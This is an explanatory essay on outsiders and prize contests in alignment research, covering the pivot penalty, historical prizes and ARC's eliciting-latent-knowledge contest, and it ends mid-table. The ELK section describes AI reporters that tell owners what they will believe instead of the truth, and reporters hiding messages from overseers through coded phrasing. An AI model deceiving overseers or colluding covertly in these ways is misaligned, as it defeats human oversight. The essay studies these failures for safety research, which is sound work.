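A newcomer's paper might be as good as a specialist's but get less attention because nobody in the field knows the author. To test this, Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same person had published in the same journal at around the same time, which would have had similar readers. The penalty was about 28% less steep in this comparison, which suggests that reputation explains some of the penalty but not most of it.

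They also looked at people with little reason to care about an author's standing. Inventors' patents were 43% less likely to cite the papers with the largest pivots than those with the smallest. Investors valued the patents with the largest pivots 29% lower, as measured by how the owner's share price moved when the patent was issued. The penalty was slightly weaker for early-career researchers, who have less of a reputation to leave behind, but it was still large.

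The penalty might also arise because people change direction when they have run out of good ideas. The researchers examined two kinds of event that gave scientists a different reason to move: the discovery that earlier findings in their area were unreliable, and the COVID-19 pandemic. Papers on COVID-19 had a median pivot of 0.82, and the penalty remained severe. The pandemic is an uncomfortable precedent for alignment because it was also an urgent problem that drew in many capable people from other fields.

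*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review published by The Unjournal, praises the study's data and the breadth of its method. But the evaluator thought the study explored the benefits of pivoting too little. The evaluator also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain the results, and questioned measuring the distance of a pivot by journals instead of fields. Hill and colleagues had found similar results when they used fields and when they counted citations over different periods, which partly answers these criticisms.

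The complaint about benefits is harder to dismiss. A physicist whose first alignment paper is poor may still write an excellent tenth. The main measure looks back only three years, so once someone has been in a new field longer than that, their successes there count as small pivots. The penalty therefore mostly describes people's early work after a move. An outsider's contest entry is early work, but a recruit who stays for ten years will do most of their research later.

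*Nature* responded to the study with an editorial that argued for encouraging scientists to explore new fields, according to Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields*. Those scientists would need support through their weaker early years, which a prize for the best entry doesn't provide.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, give a more encouraging picture of newcomers. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each paper a scientist had led in their last five years, they used software from the medical database PubMed to find the articles closest to it in content, and treated each cluster as a subfield. The 3,076 subfields averaged only about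 76 articles each when the scientist died.

The researchers compared these subfields with 31,142 others in which a similarly eminent scientist was still alive. They matched the two groups on the journal, year, citations and number of authors of the original paper, and on the scientist's age. Before the deaths, publication followed similar trends in both groups, so differences that appeared afterwards were probably caused by the deaths.

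The dead scientists' former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison would predict, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Most of the second group's extra papers were highly cited:

| Citation rank among all papers of the same year | Change in papers by people who had never worked with the scientist |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% (not distinguishable from zero) |
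| Second quarter | +1% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Third quarter | +3% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but brought in ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield increased by about 14%, while the number that cited any of its work didn't increase.

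Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge such a prominent scientist. Few of the 452 scientists could have blocked rivals directly, since only three had recently sat on grant review panels for the US National Institutes of Health and only three had edited journals. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the death of a scientist with an above-average citation record, compared with a statistically uncertain 4% for the rest. The influx also seemed smaller where the scientist's collaborators held much of the funding, but these comparisons are imprecise and don't establish a cause.

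This could apply to alignment, where a few well-known researchers have strong views about which work counts. An open contest invites outsiders, but it may not reassure them if those same researchers are the judges. However, Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping may help a new field, because shared assumptions let people build on one another's work. They don't claim that the deaths they studied were good for science overall.

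The newcomers were already established researchers, since the study could identify only authors who worked at American medical schools or had funding from the National Institutes of Health. Most had also moved between closely related topics. Someone who moves from one small cluster of papers on yeast genetics to another may keep citing the same journals, so Hill and colleagues would record a small pivot. The studies therefore conflict much less than they appear to. An established researcher can do very well after moving to a closely related topic, and a machine learning researcher taking up alignment fits that description better than a linguist or a biologist does.

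The newcomers also didn't publish more in total. Their papers in the new subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. A funder who considers alignment more important than researchers' current work may still want them to move, but should take the lost work into account.

### Why a contest can still benefit from outsiders

The pivot penalty is also compatible with the InnoCentive study, in which solvers from distant fields did at least as well as others. Hill and colleagues averaged over everyone who published, including people whom outside events pushed into a new subject. Contest entrants, by contrast, choose a problem because they think they have something to offer, and the organiser can ignore every entry but the best.

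The second difference can matter even if outsiders are much less likely to succeed. Suppose each outsider has a 2.2% chance of producing a hit and each specialist has a 7.4% chance, and that all the attempts are independent. Then:

- 100 outsiders have a 1 − 0.978¹⁰⁰, or about 89%, chance of producing at least one hit;
- 20 specialists have a 1 − 0.926²⁰, or about 79%, chance.

About 70 outsiders would have the same chance of producing a hit as the 20 specialists. Inviting all 100 outsiders as well as the specialists would raise the chance to about 98%. But if the 100 outsiders had only 20 distinct approaches between them, their chance would fall to 36%. Judges would have to read about 45 outsiders' entries for each hit, compared with 14 from specialists.

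These figures illustrate the logic of a contest, but they aren't estimates of anyone's chance of solving an alignment problem. By definition, one paper in twenty is in the top 5% of its field and year, even if the field makes no progress. A problem may stay unsolved however many people attempt it. Researchers can also cite a paper heavily because it poses a good question, supplies a useful dataset or makes a mistake that others want to correct.

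Many failed projects are never published. Hill and colleagues found that preprints with large pivots were less likely to reach a journal, so the chance that a project started by a typical outsider becomes a hit is probably below 2.2%. Contest entrants might do better because they choose their problems, or worse because they have less time. Neither study can show which effect is larger.

### Refine and the search for new approaches

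Some programmes pay people while they learn to do alignment research. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, ran one called Refine from August to October 2022 with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. The company wanted to produce researchers with original approaches, and planned to give participants a little teaching and a lot of feedback on their ideas.

Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), written by the programme's organiser, reports that none of the five participants met the goal of becoming researchers with "their own radically different agendas". Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing ones. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before working on alignment directly.

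That was a very high standard for three months' work. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, and all of them said the programme had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers thought the participants had come to understand the problem deeply. However, Conjecture notes that some participants already worked in alignment, and that other researchers gave negative feedback.

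Refine is weak evidence about outsiders because hardly any of its recruits were outsiders by discipline. Conjecture advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two communities already interested in AI risk, so applicants were alike in many ways. The organiser said there was no chance of ending up with a linguist or a sociologist. Organisers of an open contest could easily make the same mistake.

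The organiser also thought the teaching should have begun with a survey of existing research and exercises in finding flaws in alignment proposals. Participants had no assigned mentors, unlike those in MATS. Conjecture ran no second cohort, partly because the organiser had come to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions. Such training leaves them to work out later what would solve alignment, which is the hardest question.

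### PIBBSS and researchers from other disciplines

PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, recruited much more widely. It pairs researchers who study intelligent behaviour in nature or society with alignment mentors for about three months. Its first cohort, in 2022, had 20 fellows, including about five philosophers, four neuroscientists and four people from physics or complex systems. The others included biologists, economists and a chemist.

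PIBBSS judged that at least six to ten of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress, and that the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12, many of whom had known little or nothing about alignment. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey thought the fellowship had been at least as good a use of their time as the alternative. The main disappointment was that fellows published little during the programme. Some also struggled to apply ideas from subjects such as evolutionary biology to current machine learning methods. PIBBSS attributed this partly to their unfamiliarity with machine learning. Hill and colleagues found a similar lack of conventional knowledge in papers with large pivots.

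Fellows with little research experience had a harder time, so PIBBSS began to favour senior applicants. The 18 fellows of 2023 had on average about three more years of research experience than earlier fellows. In *Retrospective*, their account of that year, the organisers Nora and Dusan said they were considerably more excited about the research and saw more fellows stay in the field. One fellow, a law professor, wrote a paper on using liability law to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Another learned that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" into the study of artificial networks, and that some might not be useful there.

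PIBBSS's *Retrospective* describes the 2024 cohort, the most recent with detailed results. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features. He found that some features appear together far more often than others, rather than independently as researchers might hope. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, extended part of the mathematics behind singular learning theory, which researchers use to study how models develop during training. Both applied existing expertise to a fairly specific question within an established line of alignment research.

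Six of eight mentors rated the 2024 results at 7 out of 10 or higher. One described a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper" in research on how models work internally. That is good for someone's first few months in a field, but well short of the top 5% that Hill and colleagues counted as hits. One mentor's informal estimate can't show whether mentoring reduces the pivot penalty.

PIBBSS has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. Its 2026 call for applicants, *Apply to the Inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship*, reports that former fellows have gone on to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, Google, Oxford and Harvard, or started their own safety organisations. This is better evidence of recruitment than a count of contest entries, but it doesn't show what proportion of fellows stayed in alignment, and some might have joined the field anyway. The programme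 also judges its own influence without comparing fellows with similar applicants who didn't get a place.

Mentored entry is also expensive. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) records three grants totalling $1,686,290 for a fellowship for academics. If the grants paid for one cohort of 12 to 20 people, the cost would be $84,000 to $141,000 per person, though they may have covered more than one. A contest would cost much less per entrant, but most entrants would get neither a salary nor a mentor.

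## What large challenge prizes have produced

People who propose large alignment prizes often have a famous precedent in mind, usually the clockmaker who found a way to determine longitude at sea before astronomers did. Famous prizes are a biased sample, because few people remember the ones nobody won. Their histories are still useful because they show how far outside the field the winners were and how much of the work happened because of the prize.

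### Longitude

In 1707, a British fleet misjudged its position on the way home and struck rocks off the Isles of Scilly, killing some 2,000 sailors. In 1714, Parliament offered £20,000 for a method of finding a ship's longitude, its east–west position, to within half a degree. A navigator can find longitude by comparing the time at home with local time at sea. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so every four minutes of difference equals one degree, and an error of half a degree equals two minutes. The official trial was a voyage to the West Indies lasting about six weeks, so to stay within two minutes, a clock could gain or lose only about three seconds a day.

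John Harrison, a joiner and clockmaker, eventually built a watch that accurate. He was an outsider to astronomy, but he had apparently worked on clocks for over a decade before approaching the judges.

The longitude prize supported an approach that experts already knew. Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) points out that carrying an accurate clock was an old idea, as was the main alternative, comparing the moon's position with tables that predict it. Isaac Newton called such methods "true in the theory, but difficult to execute". In the prize's first 23 years, the judges, later known as the Board of Longitude, rejected over a hundred weak proposals one by one without meeting formally. They first met in 1737, when they gave Harrison £250 to improve his first sea clock. They went on funding him for about three decades, so for him the scheme worked more like a research grant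 than a prize.

Specialists also solved the problem by the other route. The mathematician Tobias Mayer calculated lunar tables accurate enough to use at sea. He hadn't been born when Parliament announced the prize, and he sent them to Britain 41 years after the announcement, only because friends kept urging him to.

Even with a numerical target, the judging ended in a long dispute. Harrison's watch was more accurate than the top prize required, but the Board insisted on a second voyage, then withheld half the money until Harrison showed that the watch could be copied. One Board member, the Astronomer Royal Nevil Maskelyne, preferred the lunar method and had helped to check the second trial. That looks like a conflict of interest, but the demand for proof that the watch could be copied was reasonable in one respect, since a navy needs many clocks and a single good one might be a fluke. Harrison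 appealed to the king, and Parliament made a final payment in 1773, when Harrison was 80. He received £23,065 in instalments over 36 years.

Historians disagree about what the £20,000 offer achieved. According to Works in Progress, it did little and the smaller grants mattered more. Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, used data on marine clock inventors and concluded that the prize attracted some key people and that the interim payments helped them afford the research. But an earlier version with the same title (Nicholas, 2015) found that the timing of the payments had no systematic effect on how many inventors entered or took out patents. Both findings could be true if the payments mainly kept a few exceptional people working, which wouldn't show up in a count of entrants.

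### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. In 1908, a scientific society in Göttingen announced a prize of 100,000 marks for a proof, using money left for the purpose by Paul Wolfskehl, who had studied medicine and then mathematics. Anyone could enter, and the criterion for winning was exact.

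The society received 621 attempted proofs in the first year and thousands more over the following decades. None of the amateur proofs worked. The rules were meant to limit the judges' workload by considering only published proofs and paying no sooner than two years after publication, so that other mathematicians would do most of the checking, but people sent in manuscripts anyway. Edmund Landau, a mathematician at Göttingen, printed cards with blanks for the page and line of the first mistake, and had students read the manuscripts and fill in the cards. Each proof took far less work to judge than a proposal with no clear standard would, because a single error is enough to reject a proof, but the number of submissions still made judging a burden.

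Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was a professor of number theory at Princeton. He had wanted to prove it since childhood, but began serious work only in 1986, after Ken Ribet showed that it would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, the subject of Wiles's doctorate. Wiles worked on it for seven years, mostly in secret, and announced a proof in 1993. A reviewer then found a serious gap, which Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor took about a year to repair. Wiles collected the Wolfskehl Prize in 1997, by which time inflation had reduced its value to roughly $50,000.

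The prize had almost nothing to do with this success. It offered nothing for partial progress, and for most of its history the necessary mathematics didn't exist, so an exact goal and a large reward were not enough to make the problem solvable by outsiders or anyone else.

### Contests with a score

Netflix, then mainly a DVD rental company, offered $1 million in 2006 to whoever could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software did. It released about 100 million past ratings and kept others hidden for testing. If *p*ᵢ is the predicted rating, *r*ᵢ is the rating the customer actually gave, and there are *N* hidden ratings, an entry's error was

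√( (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)² )

In the Netflix Prize, software could calculate an entry's score in moments, so additional entries cost Netflix very little to judge. Entrants could also see how much each change to their method helped. Every year the leading team could win $50,000 if it had improved enough and published its method.

Some of the most useful early work came from Brandyn Webb, an independent programmer who wrote as Simon Funk. In late 2006, Webb published a simple way to give each film and each viewer a short list of numbers and predict ratings by multiplying them together. Many of the leading teams built on it. The winners, in 2009, were seven people from three teams that had merged. They included statisticians and computer scientists from AT&T's research laboratory, two Austrian specialists in recommendation software, and two Montreal engineers who were new to the subject. A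 rival coalition matched their score but submitted about 20 minutes later.

Netflix used two methods from the first year's winning entry, which together provided about three-quarters of the improvement the prize required, but it never used the complete winning system. That system blended hundreds of models, and Netflix's engineers decided that the extra accuracy didn't justify the work of running it. By then the company was also moving to streaming, where it had other information about what people liked. The $50,000 interim prize bought most of the contest's practical value, and the last few points of accuracy did more to meet the prize criterion than to help the company.

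Structural biologists have run a similar contest, with no large cash prize, since 1994. The Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP) takes place every two years. Entrants receive the sequence of amino acids that makes up a protein and predict its three-dimensional shape. Laboratories have recently measured the real shapes but not yet published them, so nobody can look up the answers. The main score is

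GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

where *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position, and the other terms use limits of two, four and eight ångströms. A team that gets the overall fold right but the details wrong therefore earns part of the score.

In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a system from the AI company DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4 in CASP, a contest to predict protein structures. Biologists generally regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. DeepMind had first entered two years earlier, and its success is probably the best modern example of newcomers overtaking a field's specialists. But the team included people who knew the subject well, such as its leader, John Jumper, who had written a doctoral thesis on simulating proteins. AlphaFold 2 also learned from the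 many thousands of structures that biologists had measured and shared over five decades, and it used their discovery that amino acids that touch each other tend to evolve together.

Works in Progress uses CASP to argue that contests are good at refining known approaches but not at producing revolutions. "Refinement" seems too weak a word for AlphaFold 2, though it did depend on known ideas and existing data. CASP gave DeepMind a clear target and a test whose results biologists would trust, without funding the research or offering a large reward.

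### Contests with shared code

The Vesuvius Challenge is a better example of what students can do. The eruption of AD 79 turned hundreds of papyrus scrolls in the Roman town of Herculaneum into lumps of carbon that fall apart when unrolled. Brent Seales, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, had spent about two decades developing ways to scan such scrolls with X-rays and flatten the layers in software. The remaining obstacle was the ink, which also contains carbon and barely shows up in the scans. In March 2023, Seales and two technology investors, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, offered $700,000 to anyone who could read four passages of at least 140 characters each by the end of the year.

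The organizers also offered smaller prizes and required the winners to publish their code or methods. Casey Handmer, an entrepreneur with a doctorate in physics, spent hours looking at the flattened images and noticed a faint texture, like cracked mud, where there was ink. Luke Farritor, a 21-year-old student, trained a model to detect this texture and found the first word, "purple". Youssef Nader, a doctoral student in Berlin, found the same word by another method. The two then joined Julian Schilliger, a robotics student in Zurich who had written software for tracing the layers, and won the main prize with more than 2,000 characters. Specialists in ancient papyri judged the results.

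None of the three winners was a papyrologist, but all had relevant technical skills. The prize probably caused much of this progress, because it brought in people who would otherwise have been doing something else and because each step built on the one before. But the progress also depended on Seales's earlier work, which had reduced the problem to one that a student could attempt in a few months. Progress slowed when the organisers set a harder goal for 2024, reading 90% of four scrolls, which nobody achieved by the deadline. In 2025, another pair of entrants won $60,000 for finding the title of a scroll, *On Vices* by the philosopher Philodemus.

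ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems that solve unfamiliar puzzles, also requires winners to publish their code. In its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a system receives a few pairs of coloured grids. It must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Entries run on limited hardware without internet access, so entrants can't use the leading commercial models.

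The ARC Prize organisers announced the 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, up from a winning score of 24.03% in 2025. Chen received roughly $450,000 of the nearly $1 million awarded, including money from the contest's separate prizes for papers. Three other teams also passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize, which had gone unclaimed since the contest began in 2024. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest, in which systems play games without knowing the rules, with 72.56%, but that contest's $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

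Several high-ranking entries succeeded by combining existing ideas, although one of the contest's goals is to get more researchers exploring new ones. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. It had several AI agents write and test programs for each puzzle, used another agent to revise their answers, and compressed a large open model to fit the permitted hardware. Frieder credits the result to many such choices rather than to any one component.

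ARC Prize (2026) awarded an interim prize of $37,500 in the summer. Its account of the three winners shows how quickly people reused published work. The second- and third-placed entrants both adapted a template supplied by the organisers, and the third-placed entry scored best when most of the new features were switched off. Tufa Labs, which came first, found that hand-made tools hindered the model, and attributed its gains to better underlying models and to giving them images of the game. Much of the year's improvement therefore probably came from models that companies had released for other reasons.

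The prize attracted effort. After the first contest, ARC Prize (2024) knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had changed their priorities to work on the puzzles. But there is less evidence of outsiders winning. The 2025 winners were two researchers at NVIDIA, the chip company. In 2026, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, described a more unusual system with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of a public set of puzzles at very low cost. Combined with NVIDIA's published program, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, better than the 2025 winning score but about a third of Chen's.

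In 2026, software scored the contest's 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams, but people had to read the 708 papers, up from 90 in 2025. An alignment contest judged on written proposals would also need people to read a growing number of submissions.

### Prizes that nobody remembers

Two old British societies offered prizes for long enough to show what happens across a whole programme, including its failures.

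The Society of Arts in London, founded in 1754, published lists of inventions it wanted, with a reward for each. By 1798 the list had over 240 items, from ways of preserving cabbages to textile machines. Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, counted 5,932 rewards offered between 1754 and 1782, of which the society paid about a third. Most of the offers never attracted a claimant. The society probably expected this, because its income wouldn't have covered all the rewards.

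Khan blames the poor results mainly on a rule against rewarding patented inventions. People with a commercially valuable idea usually patented it and ignored the prizes, so the society's money went to areas that later produced fewer important discoveries. Critics, including some members, also complained that personal influence affected the awards. Henry Trueman Wood, a long-serving secretary of the society, later called its efforts "quite futile" and thought a committee would have needed extraordinary foresight to know which inventions to ask for.

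Works in Progress sees the same rule as a strength, because it directed money to inventions that patents wouldn't reward. The society gave awards to one of the inventors of the lifeboat and to George Smart, for a device that could replace the children who cleaned chimneys. Both readings can be right, since the prizes did little for industrial growth but some of them helped with problems that the market had neglected. AI companies already have commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, so an alignment funder's prize money would likewise add most on problems that companies have little commercial reason to solve. The funder would still need the foresight that Wood thought committees lacked.

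The Royal Agricultural Society of England had better results. Between 1839 and 1939 it tested farm machinery in competitive trials at annual shows and gave the winners medals and cash. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, by Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, compares these awards with patent records. This comparison could mislead if the judges offered prizes in areas that were already advancing quickly, because patents there would have improved anyway. For part of the period, however, the society rotated the prize categories strictly, which largely removes this problem. The prizes substantially increased the number of entries. They also raised the quality of patents at the time, most clearly under the rotation.

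*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* found that medals mattered more than money, and that inventors weren't simply moving their effort from one kind of machine to another. This is the best statistical evidence here that prizes can cause innovation. But the prizes were for machines that judges could run side by side, and the manufacturers presumably valued a medal as advertising. Neither society's record shows how likely a single large prize is to succeed on a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

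### Which alignment problems are similar

The successful contests had goals that judges could measure, though this did not prevent disputes over the Board of Longitude's prize. Most of them also rewarded or scored partial progress. Their winners could draw on many existing methods in clockmaking, statistics or machine learning. The Fermat prize rewarded only a complete proof, and the theorem remained unproved until specialists had developed the other mathematics it required.

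Most winners from outside a problem's field were experts in a method that turned out to suit the problem. Harrison knew clocks, and Farritor knew how to train a model. Similarly, the successful outsiders in the InnoCentive study were mostly experienced scientists. This pattern offers less hope to people with no relevant skill, and it is relevant only to alignment problems for which a suitable method already exists.

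| Alignment problem | Can judges measure success? | Can they measure partial progress? | Are there many existing methods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a trigger hidden in a model | Yes, because the organisers know the answer | Yes, if they hide several triggers of varying difficulty | Some, from research on how models work internally |
| Building a monitor that catches a stronger model's harmful actions | Yes, on models and actions chosen for the test | Yes, by the share caught at a fixed rate of false alarms | Yes, including methods for detecting fraud and computer intrusions |
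| Making image recognition immune to misleading changes | Only against the attacks that testers try, unless there is a proof | Yes, by the share of attacks that fail | Yes, though none has fully solved it |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Not for systems whose answers people can't check | Mostly by the judges' opinion | Few that address the hardest cases |

The first two problems look most like the contests that worked, and entrants could improve on each other's published code, as entrants in the scrolls contest did. AI systems may also soon outperform most human entrants on these problems. Outside the 2026 ARC contest, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry its reasoning from one move to the next, and 70.3% under the organisers' standard set-up. The organisers also cited the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis as evidence that AI can work exhaustively through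 open problems once somebody has formalised them. Human entrants may therefore contribute most by choosing what an AI should try, or by noticing when the score no longer measures the real problem.

Partial scores are harder to interpret in alignment than they were in the longitude contest. A clock that lost six seconds a day was plainly closer to the target than one that lost twelve, and the Board of Longitude could test either on a real voyage. A monitor that catches 99% of a current model's harmful actions may catch a far smaller share of a more capable model's, and the organisers can't yet test this.

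For problems like the last one in the table, the Board of Longitude's grants are a better precedent than its £20,000 prize. A funder could use an open call to find a few people with promising partial results, then pay them to continue. That would also help entrants who, like Harrison, need decades of support and can't afford to wait for a final decision.

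## The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran an open contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in January and February 2022, although the problem seems poorly suited to a prize. ARC's researchers had tried and failed to solve it, and anyone could enter, so the contest is the closest test so far of what outsiders can add to a hard, conceptual alignment problem.

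### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with a story about an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system operates machinery too complicated for the owners to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a video of the vault and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out plans whose predicted videos look good to the owners.

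A plan could let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The owners would see a diamond and approve the plan. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must have computed that someone would put the picture there. Its calculations therefore contain the information that the diamond is gone, and the problem is how to extract that information.

An obvious method is to add a reporter, a second part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in words. The owners would train it on simple cases in which they know what happened, and hope that it also answers truthfully in cases they can't follow. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

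- A direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the diamond has gone, it answers that the diamond has gone.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. If the camera shows a diamond, it answers that the diamond is there.

The same thing could happen with a chatbot. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, someone asks a supposedly honest model for a superintelligent insight and is told that their outgroup causes all the world's problems. The model gives this answer because it has calculated that the person is most likely to believe it.

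Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, which here measures how far its answers differ from the owners'. If the owners answer 10,000 questions correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator both match every answer and have the lowest possible loss, so training gives no basis for choosing between them. If the owners make 50 mistakes, the direct translator disagrees with them 50 times and the human simulator never does, so training favours the human simulator. The direct translator does better only on questions where an observer would be wrong but the owners somehow have the right answer.

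Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get such answers. One person could operate the vault and try to fool another, then record what really happened. But a reporter could still get a perfect score by imitating a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a person might think of. The owners could also use AI assistants to learn more about the world, but training those assistants might take far more computation than training the predictor. The predictor could therefore still rely on facts that neither the owners nor their assistants had discovered.

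The alternative is to penalise some feature of how the reporter works. Training would then minimise

*L* + *λC*

where *L* measures disagreement with the owners, *C* measures the unwanted feature, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. If both reporters have the same *L*, training favours the direct translator only when its *C* is lower. Penalising complicated reporters, for example, works if translating is simpler than imitating a person. If the predictor represents the world in a very unfamiliar way, translating may be the more complicated task, and the penalty would favour the human simulator.

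### The rules

ARC treats research on ELK as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and the breaker describes a possible world, even an unlikely one, in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case because they fear that a less reliable one could fail soon after AI systems overtake people, leaving too little time to find another.

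Contest entrants played the builder. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine features of a world that would make the problem especially hard. In such a world:

- translating the predictor's information can take far more computation than imitating a person;
- the reporter can sometimes work out what a person will believe before it works out the truth;
- tampering can be so thorough that no later check would reveal it.

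An entry won at least $5,000 if it survived every counterexample on the list, so that ARC would have to assume something new to break it. ARC offered $50,000 for an approach it hadn't considered that either seemed promising enough or would take a new idea to break. It also offered smaller awards for other useful contributions, including new counterexamples.

Entrants therefore didn't have to solve the problem. Nobody could have judged reliably whether a proposal would work on a future AI system, but ARC's researchers could judge it by looking for a flaw. This also meant that someone could win with a method that ARC already knew how to defeat.

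Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that the ELK contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. ARC then consisted of Christiano and Xu, who worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they thought they needed more experience. The rules encouraged entrants to ask "dumb" questions and to send in rough outlines for feedback.

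Entrants could also learn from one another during the contest. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC could publish the idea with a counterexample, and later entries had to survive that too. It also gave four people retroactive prizes, totalling $11,000, for proposals they had made before the contest began. One of them, David Dalrymple, received $5,000. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he estimated that he would have been only half as likely to have his idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He asked ARC to give Viteri a quarter of the money, using the Shapley value, a method of dividing credit that averages what each person adds over every order in which they could join:

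½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = ¼

Viteri's comment would have earned nothing on its own, but it added half the chance of success once Dalrymple was involved. A contest that judged sealed entries separately would have missed this kind of contribution. Viteri later won $10,000 for a full proposal.

### Hidden messages

The most popular winning idea began with a difference between the two reporters. Suppose the camera shows a diamond in two situations, but in one of them a thief has taken it. The human simulator gives the same answer both times, while the direct translator gives different answers. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more.

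A dishonest reporter can easily meet that standard by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories a person would find plausible. Its answers vary, but they are unrelated to the truth. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these proposals received only honourable mentions.

Other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter for useful answers. In the most common version, a second AI uses the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's internal state, and the reporter gets a larger reward when the guesses are more accurate. True statements about the diamond should narrow down the possibilities, while random stories are little help.

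The two AIs could get around this by developing a code. If a reporter can phrase the same answer in eight ways, its choice of phrase can carry three bits, because 2³ = 8. Over 100 answers it could send 300 bits about the predictor's state while telling the owners only what they already believed. ARC thought such a code would nearly always be possible, so a proposal that could be defeated this way also earned no more than an honourable mention.

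Better entries stopped the reporter from choosing its own words, for instance by allowing only a few possible answers. They also required its answers to be consistent, so that it couldn't make up each one separately. In the Alignment Research Center's next counterexample, the reporter hid the code in facts that the owners couldn't check. *ELK prize results* gives the example of events on the dark side of the moon. Twenty such independent yes-or-no facts could encode about a million different messages. The owners could avoid irrelevant questions, but they also can't check whether someone has tampered with the camera, which is what they most need to know.

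ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could always use such a code efficiently. These entries won prizes because assuming that it could was new and more pessimistic.

### Answers that jump

Another winning proposal used the idea that small changes in the world should usually produce small changes in a truthful answer. For example, a thief might hide the theft by raising a screen in front of the camera and playing a film of the diamond on it. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and the time halves with each attempt after that. By the tenth attempt it takes 1/512 of a second, which is too fast for the camera to catch.

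The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, and the direct translator reports a theft in both. The human simulator reports a theft in the ninth, because a person would notice the screen, but in the tenth it reports that the diamond is safe. A penalty on sudden changes should therefore favour the direct translator.

Applying the penalty requires a measure of which situations are nearly the same. The entry's natural measure was the predictor's internal state, so the reporter should give similar answers when two states are close. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its information as something like sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence, but it can change the meaning from a diamond in the vault to an empty pedestal. A truthful reporter would then have to change its answer abruptly, while the human simulator might well change its answers more smoothly.

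ARC tried to fix the idea by requiring the predictor to represent the world more continuously, but found no version that worked. It still awarded the entry $20,000, as much as anyone received for a single proposal, for a good idea and a clear understanding of why it failed.

### What 197 entries produced

ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. It also gave 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, which brought the total to $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize.

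In the results, ARC listed the winners under six broad approaches. The table counts a team as one entry and includes two entries by Karnofsky, who was ineligible for a prize because he was on ARC's board. The counts are approximate because ARC didn't always list people under every approach they had proposed.

| Approach | Winning entries listed | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
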